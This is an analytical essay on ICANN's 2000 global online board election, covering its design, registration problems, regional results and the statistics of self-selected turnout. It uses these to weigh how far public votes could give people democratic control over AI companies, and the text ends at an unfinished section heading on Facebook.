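# What ICANN's Global Online Election Teaches about Democratic Control of AI

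## Why ICANN set out to let internet users vote

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that has coordinated the internet's names and addresses since 1998. In October 2000, it let internet users anywhere in the world vote for five of its nineteen directors, and it never held such a vote again. Over 76,000 people had activated a membership by the September deadline, according to ICANN's *At Large Membership and Elections* (2000).

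A few companies decide how to train the most capable AI models, when to release them and how they should behave, and people who had no part in those decisions live with the results. Anyone who thinks those people should have a say needs a way to give them one, and the obvious candidate is an open vote like the one ICANN held.

### What ICANN decides

Computers find each other on the internet by number. The domain name system lets people use names instead, by translating an address such as icann.org into its number. Every name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com, .org or a country's two-letter code, and when ICANN began, thirteen computers called root servers held the master list of those endings. If an ending is missing from the list, almost nobody can reach the sites under it. *ICANN's Global Elections* (Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues, 2000), a study for two American public interest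 groups, called this virtually the only point of central control on the internet, and one that companies or governments might want to use for their own purposes.

Much of ICANN's work is technical coordination, and some people at the time thought it should be left to experts. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), a report by the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, a group of ten research teams around the world, gave the fullest reply. It pointed to three decisions ICANN had already made, none of which engineering could settle. ICANN had chosen which new domain endings to create and which firms would run them, and so handed out valuable franchises. It had set up a procedure for disputes between trademark owners and people who had registered similar names, which meant deciding how much each side's rights should count. And it had written rules about competition and the permitted uses of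 names into its contracts with the firms that run the endings.

The group also argued that experts run air traffic control but answer to elected officials, whom the public can vote out if planes collide. That seems right, but air traffic controllers work under a national government, and ICANN had no world government to work under.

### A private body with a public job

Until 1998 the internet's names and numbers were managed in the United States, rather informally. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had kept the lists since he was a graduate student, later under contracts with the US Defense Department. A company called Network Solutions registered names in .com, .org and .net under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. By the late 1990s hardly anyone was happy with this arrangement. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department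 of Commerce, listed the complaints in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement that became known as the White Paper: Network Solutions faced no competition, trademark disputes were multiplying, and a growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say in how the internet was run. NTIA also argued that names had become too valuable for people with no formal accountability to the internet community to add new domain endings as they saw fit.

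The government handed the job to a new private nonprofit. NTIA thought a private body would be more flexible than a government, and it wanted to keep official government representatives off the board. This left undecided whom the nonprofit would answer to.

Two ideas in the White Paper shaped what followed. The first is legitimacy, which gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept a decision as rightly made. A losing candidate, for example, has that reason only if the votes were counted honestly. NTIA wrote that the new board should "derive legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders". The second is capture, in which an organised interest controls a public process and makes it serve that interest instead of the public. Taxi owners who fill the commission that issues taxi licences, for example, could keep new drivers waiting to limit competition. NTIA asked for a decision-making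 process that would guard against capture.

ICANN also needed legitimacy for a practical reason: it had almost no power to compel anyone. Internet providers or governments could set up rival root servers and ignore it, as the NGO and Academic ICANN Study pointed out, so its authority depended on their continued cooperation.

The founders' solution was to split the board. Nine directors would come from three "Supporting Organizations", made up of the companies, engineers and institutions that dealt with addresses, technical protocols and domain names. Another nine would come from an "At Large" membership of individual users, and ICANN's president would hold the nineteenth seat. Notes from a public meeting that ICANN held in Singapore in March 1999 describe At Large as being for users and the Supporting Organizations as being for the internet's "supply side". The Carter Center, an American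 organisation that observes elections around the world, later monitored ICANN's election. Its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* described the purpose of the split as balance between the two groups.

ICANN promised an election by its At Large members before anyone knew who those members would be or how they would vote. Berman and colleagues found that the original bylaws left the article on members blank, with a note that it was "reserved for use when the Corporation has members". An early draft let the board choose some other method if a membership proved unworkable. Critics objected, and on 6 November 1998 Esther Dyson, the interim chairman, wrote to the Commerce Department that the board had removed that clause. Some people still feared that the appointed directors would amend the bylaws to drop the members altogether. "We commit that this will not happen,"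 Dyson wrote in the letter, which NTIA (1998) published. She also conceded that no one had yet devised a membership structure that was generally accepted as practical.

Palfrey, then director of Harvard's Berkman Center, judged in his history *The End of the Experiment* (2004) that ICANN's founders had agreed on incompatible principles, because they wanted a private corporation that was also open and representative of the whole world. This is too strong as a general rule, since cooperatives are private companies whose members elect the board, but a cooperative, unlike ICANN, knows who its members are.

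### The quarrel over direct election

The board's early resolutions were cautious. In Berlin in May 1999, it said that members should pay most of the cost of an election and that the stability of the internet came first, as ICANN's *At-Large Membership Structure* (1999) records. By October it had adopted bylaws under which users would elect a council of eighteen, and the council would choose the nine directors.

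In a briefing for its Cairo meeting, ICANN (2000) gave two reasons for having members elect a council instead of electing directors themselves. A council would add some deliberation to the choice of directors. It would also help ICANN avoid the default rules of California law, under which members who elect a nonprofit's directors may gain legal rights over it, including the right to sue on its behalf, often against its own directors (a derivative lawsuit). The plan limited the election in other ways too. Voting could not start until 5,000 people had joined. Members would fill only six council seats at first, and the results would lapse unless two-thirds of the sitting board then found the process "fair and effective".

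Two Washington groups spent three months examining the plan: Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties online. The Markle Foundation requested and paid for the study. Berman and colleagues consulted about fifty people in and around ICANN, along with outside election experts, and found almost uniform scepticism about the plan.

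Critics of the council argued that it would make capture easier. Under simple majority voting, a group that won half of the council seats could fill all nine places on the board, whereas in direct elections it would have to win nine separate contests. They also argued that users would have little reason to join if they could only choose the people who chose the directors.

Most of their warnings, though, applied to any open vote. Tens of millions of people could potentially vote, but few of them knew what ICANN was, and the quorum was 5,000. A company with a stake in domain names could enrol tens of thousands of employees and shareholders. A government could mobilise its citizens, and a political group its supporters. Berman and colleagues thought that, paradoxically, the narrower and duller ICANN's mission looked, the fewer people would join and the easier it would be for a small, determined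 group to take over.

Turnout is votes cast as a share of a stated group, so it depends on which group is chosen. If all of 5,000 members had voted, turnout would have been 100 per cent among members but 0.01 per cent among 50 million internet users. Self-selection is participation by whoever chooses to take part, as in a phone-in poll. ICANN's early applicants were self-selected. Of the 3,674 applications that ICANN had received by 25 February 2000, 2,599 came from North America and 38 from Africa, according to figures that Berman and colleagues took from a trade magazine. Some of that gap reflects who was online in 2000.

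Berman and colleagues considered ways ICANN could have limited the electorate to people who knew the subject, and saw drawbacks in each. Limiting the vote to holders of domain names would have favoured corporations, which already had strong influence over the other nine seats, and would have excluded some of the engineers who understood the system best. A membership fee might have drawn more committed voters and made mass enrolment expensive, but it would also have worked like a poll tax. By reducing the number of ordinary voters, it could have helped any group rich enough to pay its supporters' fees.

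In the end they recommended going ahead with a broad electorate and direct voting, as a first experiment. They wanted binding limits on ICANN's mission, an independent authority to run the election, proportional representation, and a later date if necessary. They wrote that without much more work, ICANN could not claim that the vote would give it legitimacy. They acknowledged that their contacts were mostly American. Their evidence is also limited because it reflects what insiders feared. When every faction tells an interviewer that some other faction will capture the board, the answers show a good deal of mistrust but are much weaker evidence of how likely capture was.

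### The Cairo compromise

The board dropped the council at its Cairo meeting on 10 March 2000. The Carter Center attributed the reversal to a full debate in which campaign groups spoke strongly against indirect election. Under the terms recorded in ICANN's *Meeting of the Board Minutes 10 March 2000* (2000), members in each of five world regions would directly elect one director by 1 November. A board-appointed committee would nominate candidates, and members could add others by petition. A study of the whole idea of At Large membership would follow, after which the board would decide about any further elections.

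The compromise left four seats out of the election, and the board filled them by extending the terms of four of its appointed directors until late 2001. One director, Amadeu Abril i Abril, proposed removing the extension, but his motion failed by nine votes to two, with three abstentions.

The board's stated reason was that At Large directors should not be able to control its actions by themselves. Nine directors out of nineteen could not have done so at a full meeting anyway, since a majority is ten. But nine could have blocked changes to the bylaws, which needed two-thirds of the board, or thirteen votes, while five could not. Users therefore got their direct vote but lost a likely veto over changes to the bylaws, which promised them seats. The board later ended the elections by rewriting those bylaws.

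Direct voting met one of the objections Berman and colleagues had raised, but not the others. It made matters worse in one respect, because a region with a single seat cannot have proportional representation. Some of the people they consulted had also warned that regional seats would be easiest to capture where few local people were interested. That warning applied to Africa, which had 38 applicants and now had its own seat.

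ICANN's briefing had listed four possible structures: an open membership with direct election, a membership of "stakeholders" only, an open membership with a nominating committee, and the council. All four depended on people coming forward to join. None used sortition, which means choosing members by lottery, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population. Courts find jurors in roughly this way, by drawing names from a list. A town where half the people rent their homes might draw a panel of a hundred and make sure that fifty are tenants. The two main alternatives to an open vote, the deliberative poll and the citizens' assembly, both start with random selection.

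### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *NAIS Interim Report* (2001) places ICANN on a range between a purely private business and a government agency. The public almost never chooses the directors of a private business, but it almost always has some control, direct or indirect, over a government agency. ICANN was private in form, but it made choices of a public kind and had taken over functions that a government used to perform.

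Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are more like private organizations than ICANN was. They have investors and customers, no government handed them their work, and they never promised users half the board. But their effects seem much more public, because their decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release, or what it will refuse to do, affect people who have never used their products. So only part of the argument for a public voice in ICANN applies to them. It supports giving the public some say over the decisions that affect it most, but it is a weaker argument for letting the public elect directors.

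In one way, AI is a better test of global online elections than ICANN was. Palfrey blamed ICANN's failure largely on its subject, which was too narrow and technical to hold wide interest, and thought that a global experiment in voting would need an institution whose work mattered more directly to users. AI companies fit that description, so apathy about domain names in 2000 is poor evidence that people would ignore a vote on AI. Unfortunately, the higher stakes would also give interest groups more reason to try to capture the vote.

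This problem is worse for AI because far more money is involved. At the Cairo meeting, ICANN's board capped the fee for a firm to find its next chief executive at $125,000 plus expenses. Frontier AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing, and a business with that much at risk could pay for a very large campaign. A bad decision by ICANN might also give a franchise to the wrong firm or take a name from its rightful holder, but a later board could usually correct that, whereas some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI would be irreversible.

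ICANN also oversaw a single root, so a vote that bound ICANN bound the whole system. Several rival companies in more than one country build frontier AI models, and a public vote that bound one of them would leave the others free. This is one reason why people who propose pacing AI development look to governments. ICANN also needed the consent of the people it affected, because people on the network could in principle abandon it. An AI company's customers can leave too, but people who are affected by its models without being customers don't have that option.

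## The 2000 election step by step: registration, nomination, voting and count

ICANN began signing up voters on 25 February 2000, two weeks before its board decided in Cairo that the voters themselves would elect directors. Registration closed on 31 July, members put forward candidates in August and early September, and voting ran from 1 to 10 October.

### Who could vote

ICANN's *Rules for 2000 At Large Director Selection Process* let anyone aged sixteen or over, in any country, become a member. Applicants gave a full legal name, a working email address and a postal address, and agreed to prove their identity, age and residence if ICANN audited the membership. Companies could not join. Membership was free because a Markle Foundation grant helped pay for it. Members voted in the region where they lived, but candidates stood in the region of their citizenship, so a Ghanaian living in Paris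 would have voted in Europe and stood in Africa.

To join, an applicant first filled in a form on ICANN's website. ICANN then sent a member number and password by email and a personal identification number (PIN) by post (ICANN, 2000). The applicant had to enter all three on the website by 8 September to activate the membership. Only activated members could vote, and they needed the same three codes to cast a ballot.

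The letter was meant to tie an online account to a real person, because anyone can open many email accounts but a letter has to reach a physical address. It was still a weak check, because ICANN had to accept several members at one address to allow for families, and the Carter Center thought that somebody with several email accounts could register more than once without much difficulty. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study (2001) described ICANN as trading some protection against fraud for an election that was affordable and open to people around the world.

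### A server built for a hundred applications a day

ICANN expected few people to register. In 1999, many people around it had doubted that enough users would care about domain names to make up an electorate. Its goal at launch was 5,000 to 10,000 members. According to the Carter Center, it informally expected about 20,000 registrants at most, and it based its staffing, budget and computer system on that estimate. Mike Roberts, ICANN's president, told the board in July that the servers could take about 100 applications a day, with peaks of 500. At 100 a day, the 158-day registration period would have produced 15,800 applications, about a tenth of the number ICANN received.

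ICANN had plenty of warning. On 9 May, with twelve weeks to go, it announced that nearly 15,000 people had applied. By mid-July the servers were receiving about 1,000 applications a day and often went down. A late surge followed, particularly from the Asia-Pacific region, where press coverage and national registration drives had raised interest. On the busiest day ICANN processed 24,310 registrations. Roberts had told the board that the system was hard to upgrade, but ICANN eventually upgraded it, which suggests it could have done so sooner.

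ICANN (2000) admitted on 31 July that many people who tried to register near the end had failed. Nobody knows how many gave up. ICANN kept to the deadline because, it said, any postponement would have made it impossible to complete the election that year. The Carter Center accepted that a long extension might have forced a delay, but it judged the shortage of capacity largely foreseeable and preventable. Its observer was among those who had warned that interest could suddenly jump.

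### From 158,000 applications to 34,035 votes

ICANN lost a large part of its electorate at each later stage. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the number of activated members at the deadline.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 158,000 | – | ICANN's announcement of 31 July |
| Valid records | 143,806 | 91% | A later ICANN figure, cited by the Carter Center |
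| Activated members | 76,183 | 53% | ICANN's final total, 8 September |
| Votes cast | 34,035 | 45% | ICANN's results, 10 October |

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study gives a higher initial total of 176,837 registrations and says that postal returns and other problems removed 33,043 of them. That leaves 143,794 valid applicants, twelve fewer than the Carter Center's figure. Duplicate entries made up about 9 per cent of the study's initial total, or some 16,000 records, which would account for most of the gap between the two sources' initial totals.

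The largest loss came at activation, which about 67,600 people with valid records never completed. Some of them probably never received their PIN. Many letters may have gone missing, especially in countries with poor postal services or a different alphabet. These would be in addition to the 10,000 or so that the NGO and Academic ICANN Study counted as returned, since the valid total already excludes those records. ICANN printed every address in the Latin alphabet, which probably made delivery harder in China and Japan, and undeliverable letters from China were still coming back when the Carter Center wrote its report. Other applicants lost interest or never understood that there was a second step. The Carter Center said it could not tell how much each cause mattered.

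Dividing ICANN's activated totals by its preliminary application counts gives a rough estimate that 65 per cent of European applicants activated their memberships, compared with 49 per cent in North America and about 40 per cent in Africa and Asia-Pacific. Lost letters may explain some of the shortfall in Africa and Asia-Pacific, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the North American rate was also low even though the post there is reliable and addresses use the Latin alphabet. Probably about half of those who filled in the free online form would not have activated their memberships even with a perfect postal service.

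### Two ways onto the ballot

Candidates could be nominated by a committee or by the members. The board appointed a nominating committee of seven, which heard from more than 400 people and named 18 candidates at the end of July. It chose five for Europe, four for North America and two for Africa, and did not explain the difference. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study called the committee basically unaccountable and its process opaque.

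ICANN's *At Large Director Selection Plan* (2000), which the board adopted in Yokohama on 16 July, required any other candidate to be endorsed by 2 per cent of the activated members in the region, or by 20 members if that was more. The supporters had to live in at least two countries, and each member could endorse one person. No region could have more than seven candidates in all, except in a tie.

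Under the 2 per cent rule, candidates needed 768 endorsements in Asia-Pacific, 471 in Europe, 214 in North America and 72 in Latin America. In Africa, 2 per cent of the membership was seven people, so the minimum of 20 applied. ICANN's *Africa Region Candidates for Member-Nomination* (2000) lists three candidates there, of whom only Calvin Browne reached the minimum, with 51 endorsements. Worldwide, 161 people sought nomination this way, and about nine of them were among the 27 names on the five final ballots.

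An early draft of the rules set the threshold at 10 per cent, which campaigners for users attacked as impossible to meet, particularly since candidates could not contact the members. The North American figures support their objection. *Statistics for North America* (bertola.eu, 2000), which drew on ICANN's data, shows Karl Auerbach leading with 634 endorsements, followed by Barbara Simons with 465 and Emerson Tiller with 393. A 10 per cent rule would have required more than 1,060. Unless their supporters had agreed to back fewer people, all three would have missed the ballot, including Auerbach, who went on to win the seat. Members' own nominees won in two of the five regions, so the threshold mattered more than most of the broader questions argued over in the election.

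The cap of seven could have excluded candidates with enough support, because the committee named its candidates first and so decided how many places were left. In Europe it left two, and 74 people sought them. But the NGO and Academic ICANN Study found that nobody who reached 2 per cent lost a place. It raised greater concerns about the running totals that ICANN displayed during the nomination period. Members who endorsed late had a reason to choose someone already close to the threshold, so a candidate who started a few days behind could struggle to catch up.

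### The campaign

ICANN wanted a campaign with little spending or mudslinging. It gave each candidate a web page in a standard format and ran an online forum where each member could ask up to ten questions. Candidates chose which questions to answer. They could not see the membership list or email voters, but ICANN sent members a weekly reminder with links to the candidates' pages.

Alan Levin, a candidate for the African seat, asked in *ICANN At Large Board members* (Levin, 2000) how many directors the At Large members should have. In reply, his rival Nii Quaynor pointed to the nine in the original bylaws.

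The Carter Center's observers read the forums daily and found the debate surprisingly substantive, with few personal attacks. They also thought it would have bored the average internet user, and noticed that a few people with a lot of spare time did much of the talking. Appeals to national pride troubled them more. Many voters knew neither the candidates nor the issues, and nationality was an easy way to choose.

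Several candidates resented having no way to reach the voters. ICANN had little choice by then, because it had promised applicants that it would protect their data. But the ban disadvantaged unknown candidates, who needed the list far more than those already promoted by newspapers, an employer or a large organisation. Some campaigning took place elsewhere. Harvard's Berkman Center held a live debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with six of the seven North American candidates, and broadcast it online.

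### Why voters ranked the candidates

The board had appointed an Election Committee of two directors and five outsiders to propose the voting rules. With up to seven names on a ballot, the committee worried that the leading candidate might get only 20 or 25 per cent of the vote. That was weak support for a director whose job was partly to give ICANN legitimacy. A second round between the top two would have solved this, but ICANN did not want to pay for another election. Proportional representation was impossible with one seat per region. The committee proposed two systems to the board.

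In approval voting, voters tick every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. It is easy to explain and to count. Its main drawback is that a tick for a second choice may help defeat the voter's first choice. The winner may also still have ticks from fewer than half the voters.

In preferential voting, voters rank the candidates. Suppose 100 people vote, and 40 rank Ann first, 35 rank Ben first and 25 rank Cal first. Nobody has the 51 votes needed for a majority, so Cal, in last place, drops out, and each of those 25 ballots goes to the voter's second choice. If 20 go to Ben and five to Ann, Ben wins by 55 to 45, although Ann started ahead.

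Most of the committee preferred ranking, and the board chose it in Yokohama. It allowed the winner to claim a majority after a single round of voting. The Carter Center recorded objections that voters might find the system too complicated, that some preferences drop out of the count, and that the winner may be merely the candidate people dislike least. Only the complexity drew many complaints in 2000. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study found that many voters did not know the system and that ICANN's explanations were long and hard to follow. One voter complained on the Interesting People mailing list that they had learned only after voting that members could rank as few or as many candidates as they wished.

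### Ten days in October

ICANN hired a New York company, election.com, to run the voting but kept the membership list to itself to protect members' privacy. Whenever somebody tried to vote, election.com's computers therefore had to send an encrypted query to ICANN's and wait for an answer before accepting the ballot.

This connection failed almost at once. By ICANN's account, some 2,800 members got an error message when they tried to vote in the first twelve hours. ICANN emailed them, and 2,685 then voted, but the other 115 did not. The connection failed again in the last hour of voting on 10 October. ICANN and election.com agreed on the spot to extend voting by half an hour, while two Carter Center observers watched in New York. The results for all five regions came out within minutes of the close.

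### How Karl Auerbach won North America

In four regions, a candidate won a majority on the first count. North America had seven candidates and 3,449 voters, and no candidate reached the 1,725 votes needed for a majority.

Under ICANN's rule, the candidate with the fewest votes then dropped out, each of that candidate's ballots moved to the next name on it, and the computer checked again for a majority. A ballot with no further names was "exhausted" and left the count. Five candidates dropped out this way before anyone had a majority.

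The NGO and Academic ICANN Study names Auerbach, Simons, Tiller and the law professor Lawrence Lessig as the four most popular candidates, which means that Lyman Chapin, Donald Langenberg and Harris Miller went out first. All three were choices of the nominating committee. Tiller and Lessig followed, and at the sixth stage Auerbach, an engineer at Cisco Systems and one of the board's harshest critics, beat Simons. (The Carter Center puts this in the fifth round, presumably because it counted the five redistributions and left out the first tally.)

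Auerbach still had no majority when three candidates were left, so the result depended on whether and how the third-placed candidate's supporters had ranked the other two. He won a majority of the ballots still in the count, which were fewer than 3,449 because some ranked none of the remaining candidates.

Ranking the candidates probably did not change the general direction of the result. The four leading candidates all described themselves as advocates for users, and a first-past-the-post vote would almost certainly have elected one of them too. But it might have elected a different one, and with a much smaller share of the vote.

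### One director for 130 votes

The table gives the members, votes and turnout that ICANN published with the results. The membership figures add up to 76,502, which is 319 more than ICANN's total at the deadline, but the difference hardly affects the percentages. The last column shows the relative weight of a vote in each region, with a vote in Asia-Pacific counted as one.

| Region | Members | Votes | Turnout among members | Winner | Winner's share on first count | Weight of a vote |
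|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor (Ghana) | 52% | 136.5 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos (Brazil) | 67% | 12.7 |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach (United States) | No majority | 5.1 |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn (Germany) | 52% | 1.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh (Japan) | 79% | 1 |

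Quaynor won Africa's seat with 67 votes. If two of those voters had chosen somebody else, Africa would have needed a second count. Katoh received about 14,000 votes, more than all the European candidates combined, and also won one seat. *ICANN to use IRV for worldwide election of board members*, a note by the American electoral reform group FairVote, had predicted highly disproportionate results because 80 per cent of the voters lived in two of the five regions.

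The Election Committee knew this and recommended regional seats anyway. ICANN's bylaws required the board to include directors from all five regions. The Supporting Organizations had filled their nine seats without regard to geography, so only the At Large seats could guarantee that the board met the requirement. The committee also thought that regions where few people were online, such as Africa and Latin America, would have little chance of electing anyone on a single worldwide ballot. It thought a board without directors from these regions would have less legitimacy in much of the world.

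The vote supports that last argument. If ICANN had shared out the five seats in proportion to votes cast, Asia-Pacific would have had three, Europe two and the other regions none. Under a winner-takes-all system, a united bloc in Asia-Pacific could have filled all five seats, since the region cast 52 per cent of the votes. People had expected the United States to dominate instead. The Associated Press story that ran as CBS News' *Critic Elected To Internet Board* explained regional voting as a way to limit US influence. But North America cast only a tenth of the votes, and the regional system protected its seat too.

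Another argument was that five separate contests would be harder to capture than one. The committee did not find this compelling, though the NGO and Academic ICANN Study gave it more weight. The argument seems to hold for the five seats as a group but not for any single seat, since 66 votes were enough for a majority in Africa.

The regions were also very large. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study pointed out that members in Israel, India and Indonesia shared one director, though they would disagree on many issues. It still considered five regions reasonable because they brought some diversity to the board, while a fuller system of political representation might have interfered with ICANN's search for consensus and pushed it into policymaking it should avoid.

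The Election Committee expected the imbalance to be temporary because ICANN would fill the remaining four At Large seats later, perhaps in a worldwide ballot in which every vote counted equally. The Carter Center compared this arrangement to a parliament with two chambers, one representing people and the other representing territories. ICANN held only the territorial part of the election, so nothing offset the 136-to-1 ratio.

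### The Carter Center's verdict

The Carter Center's report concluded that the election was largely "open, competitive, and transparent". It called registration seriously flawed but valid as a basis for the list of voters, and it judged that the overall design had satisfactorily set the conditions for an acceptable election. The candidates and voters accepted the results without serious complaint, and the five winners took their seats. Charles Costello, who wrote the report, had observed elections in many countries and was amazed at how well this one had turned out, but he also wrote that it should be considered experimental.

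People had tried and failed to break into election.com's systems, and the Center thought the technology protected the casting and counting of votes well. But it found it virtually impossible to assess whether the voters' list was sound, whether the PINs had stayed secure and whether the ballot had been secret. One person could have registered several times, and an organisation could have done the same on a large scale. Somebody in Asia had apparently registered people in batches, so some members may have had others vote for them. The Center acknowledged that this kind of fraud could change the outcome of an election.

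ICANN knew about these weaknesses and accepted them, and everyone relied on good faith. Some people argued that the low stakes were the real safeguard, because nobody would bother to steal a seat on ICANN's board. A vote on whether to release a frontier AI model would not have that protection. The Carter Center warned that controls would have to improve significantly as the stakes rose and the electorate grew.

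Its inspection was also fairly thin and not fully independent. Costello had sat on the Election Committee, so he was assessing rules he had helped to write, and he acknowledges in his report that this part of the work was not truly independent observation. ICANN's rules provided for a monitoring panel of three to seven impartial people with access to all the information they needed. The panel never operated, because some members of the old committee had conflicts of interest and few or none of the others had the time. The Center's staff continued monitoring informally by reading the official forums and watching the count, but most of what they knew about the registration drives was second-hand.

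The effect of the registration server's collapse can be roughly estimated. The Carter Center noted that observers usually treat technical failures leniently because they assume all groups are affected equally, but this failure mainly affected Asia-Pacific, where most of the surge came from. Each region had one seat, so missing Asian voters could only have changed the Asian result. Katoh finished about 12,000 votes ahead of Lulin Gao, and only about one in five applicants in the region voted. To overturn his lead, the server would have had to shut out about 65,000 people who all preferred Gao, which is hard to believe.

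No similar estimate is possible for false registrations. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not establish how much fraud there had been or whether ICANN had authenticated its voters adequately, because nobody had collected some of the necessary data and the study could not obtain the rest. Turnout figures, for example, came only as totals, with no breakdown by country. The study could not tell whether ICANN was withholding data or the election system had been unable to produce it. Either way, it called ICANN's failure to plan for a proper analysis disappointing, since the whole election was supposed to be an experiment.

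## Turnout: what 34,035 self-selected votes can show

About 45 per cent of ICANN's activated members voted in October 2000. Their 34,035 votes came to only 22 per cent of the number of people who had applied, because many applicants dropped out before they could vote. Palfrey also divided the votes by the 375 million internet users that a forecasting firm had expected worldwide that year, and got less than 0.01 per cent (about one user in 11,000).

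These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 45 per cent shows that people who took the trouble to join were fairly interested in the result. But it leaves out everyone who never joined, and an organisation can raise it by making membership harder to get, so that only the keenest people join. The 0.009 per cent is a better guide to whether ICANN could claim to speak for internet users in general.

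When turnout is low, the voters may hold different views from the public, and they may be too few to authorise anyone to act for the rest. Either problem can occur without the other. A random sample of 1,000 people may match the public closely, but nobody has authorised those people to choose a director. In many countries older people vote more than younger ones, so the voters at a general election don't match the public, but they still authorise a government.

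### Do the voters think like the public?

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how large a random sample would be as accurate as a self-selected one:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

- n_eff is the effective sample size, meaning the size of the equally accurate random sample.
- f is the share of the population that took part, here the votes divided by all internet users.
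- ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion in question. It is zero if supporters and opponents vote at the same rate, and positive if supporters vote more.

The formula follows from an exact expression for the error in a self-selected result, ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, a measure of how divided people are. On a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 if they are evenly split and smaller if most of them agree. The typical error of a random sample of n people is about σ/√n. Setting the two errors equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size.

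For ICANN, f is 34,035 divided by 375 million, or 0.0000908. Suppose ICANN had asked its voters a yes-or-no question, internet users were evenly split on it, and ρ was 0.001. The error would be 0.001 × 105 × 0.5, or about 5 points, so the vote would have been about 55 to 45. The effective sample size would be about 91, meaning that ICANN could have learned as much about public opinion from a random sample of 91 people as from the 34,035 votes.

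The value of ρ in this example is an assumption. Nobody knows the real value, and ICANN could not have calculated it from its own data, because the data included no non-voters to compare with the voters. Pollsters can calculate ρ for their polls only after an election shows what the whole electorate chose. The example also simplifies the 2000 election, in which each region had different candidates and most internet users had no opinion about any of them.

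With so few voters, even a correlation of 0.001 matters. It means that about 100 in every million supporters voted, compared with 81 in every million opponents, so supporters were nearly a quarter more likely to vote. One energetic campaign could produce a gap of that size. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed value of ρ. At 0.0003, the vote would be about as informative as a random sample of 1,000. At 0.003, it would be off by about 16 points and about as informative as a random sample of ten.

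American polling suggests that 0.001 is not an extreme choice. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, compared a survey of 60,000 Americans with the 2024 presidential result. Among respondents who had actually voted, ρ averaged −0.0030 for support for Donald Trump and 0.0013 for support for Kamala Harris. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but they predicted Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as random samples of 12 to 22 people would. The survey's organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. ICANN did not attempt this with its voters. Still, a presidential poll is weak evidence about a vote on domain names.

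A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so 95 in 100 such samples would land within 3 points of the truth. The margin for a sample of 91 is more than 10 points. So if ρ was 0.001, ICANN would have learned far more about users' opinions by questioning 1,000 users at random than by counting 34,035 votes. The vote would have been as accurate as the sample of 1,000 only if supporters and opponents had voted at rates within about 7 per cent of each other.

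The large number of votes also makes the error harder to notice. Someone who mistook ICANN's voters for a random sample would have reported a margin of error of about half a point and been very confident in a figure that was off by 5 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this tendency of larger datasets to make people more confident in wrong estimates.

Pollsters try to correct such errors by weighting, or counting some answers more than others so that the sample resembles the population. ICANN could have weighted votes by region, but people who care enough to vote probably also differ from their neighbours, and regional weights can't fix that. Meng found that weighting often reduces the error but almost never makes a large self-selected sample as good as a random one. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that the older measure of effective sample size,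 which many survey researchers use, ignores any selection bias that remains after weighting.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) criticized the formula while defending a very large COVID-19 survey against an attack based on Meng's work. It objected that ρ covers only selection error and does not help to judge whether a survey can track a trend. Both points seem fair, but neither helps ICANN much. A single vote has no trend to track, and false registrations or confusing ballots would add to the selection bias.

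Larger votes can have the same problem, because accuracy depends on the share of the population that votes, not the number of votes. If 10 million of the world's 8 billion people voted on a question about AI, and the correlation between voting and opinion (ρ) was 0.003, the result would be about as accurate as a random sample of 140 people. Anyone who wants to know what the public thinks should therefore start with a random sample, as deliberative polls do.

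### Can a small vote authorise a representative?

Elections do more than measure opinion. ICANN's vote was open to almost any internet user. On one view, people who could have voted but didn't left the choice to those who did, and so consented to the result. National elections depend on something like this, since a member of parliament also represents people who didn't vote.

The argument that not voting is a form of consent works when people know about the vote, can take part without much trouble, and understand that others will decide if they don't. It works quite well for the about 42,000 activated members who didn't vote, because ICANN had sent them codes and weekly reminders. It is weaker for the about 82,000 applicants who never activated their memberships, some of whom never got their letter. It fails for nearly everyone else, because people can't consent by ignoring a vote they don't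 know about. Applicants made up about 0.04 per cent of internet users, and most of the others had probably never heard of ICANN.

ICANN's own reviewers drew a broad conclusion from low participation. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) describes eight months of meetings and online discussion about the future of the membership. The committee notified more than 143,000 people who had registered for the election, but its meetings drew about 45 people on average. On its forum, 100 people posted, and six of them wrote more than half of the messages. The committee reasonably wondered how many people wanted a membership. It also concluded that the wider internet community would give its "tacit approval" to any structure that seemed best for the internet's stability. But participation this low would have been consistent with support for almost any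 plan, including the open vote that the committee wanted to drop.

Without the vote, ICANN's board would have chosen all of the user directors, and even Nii Quaynor's 67 votes in Africa were better than none. Palfrey's judgement that ICANN's attempt to gain legitimacy through representation "failed spectacularly" therefore seems too harsh on the vote itself. The five winners could truthfully say that they had won an open contest, though not that the world's internet users had chosen them. That was probably enough for five directors who could argue and object but could not outvote the other fourteen, but it would not justify a decision that bound everyone, such as whether a company may release a dangerous AI model.

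### Facebook's three votes

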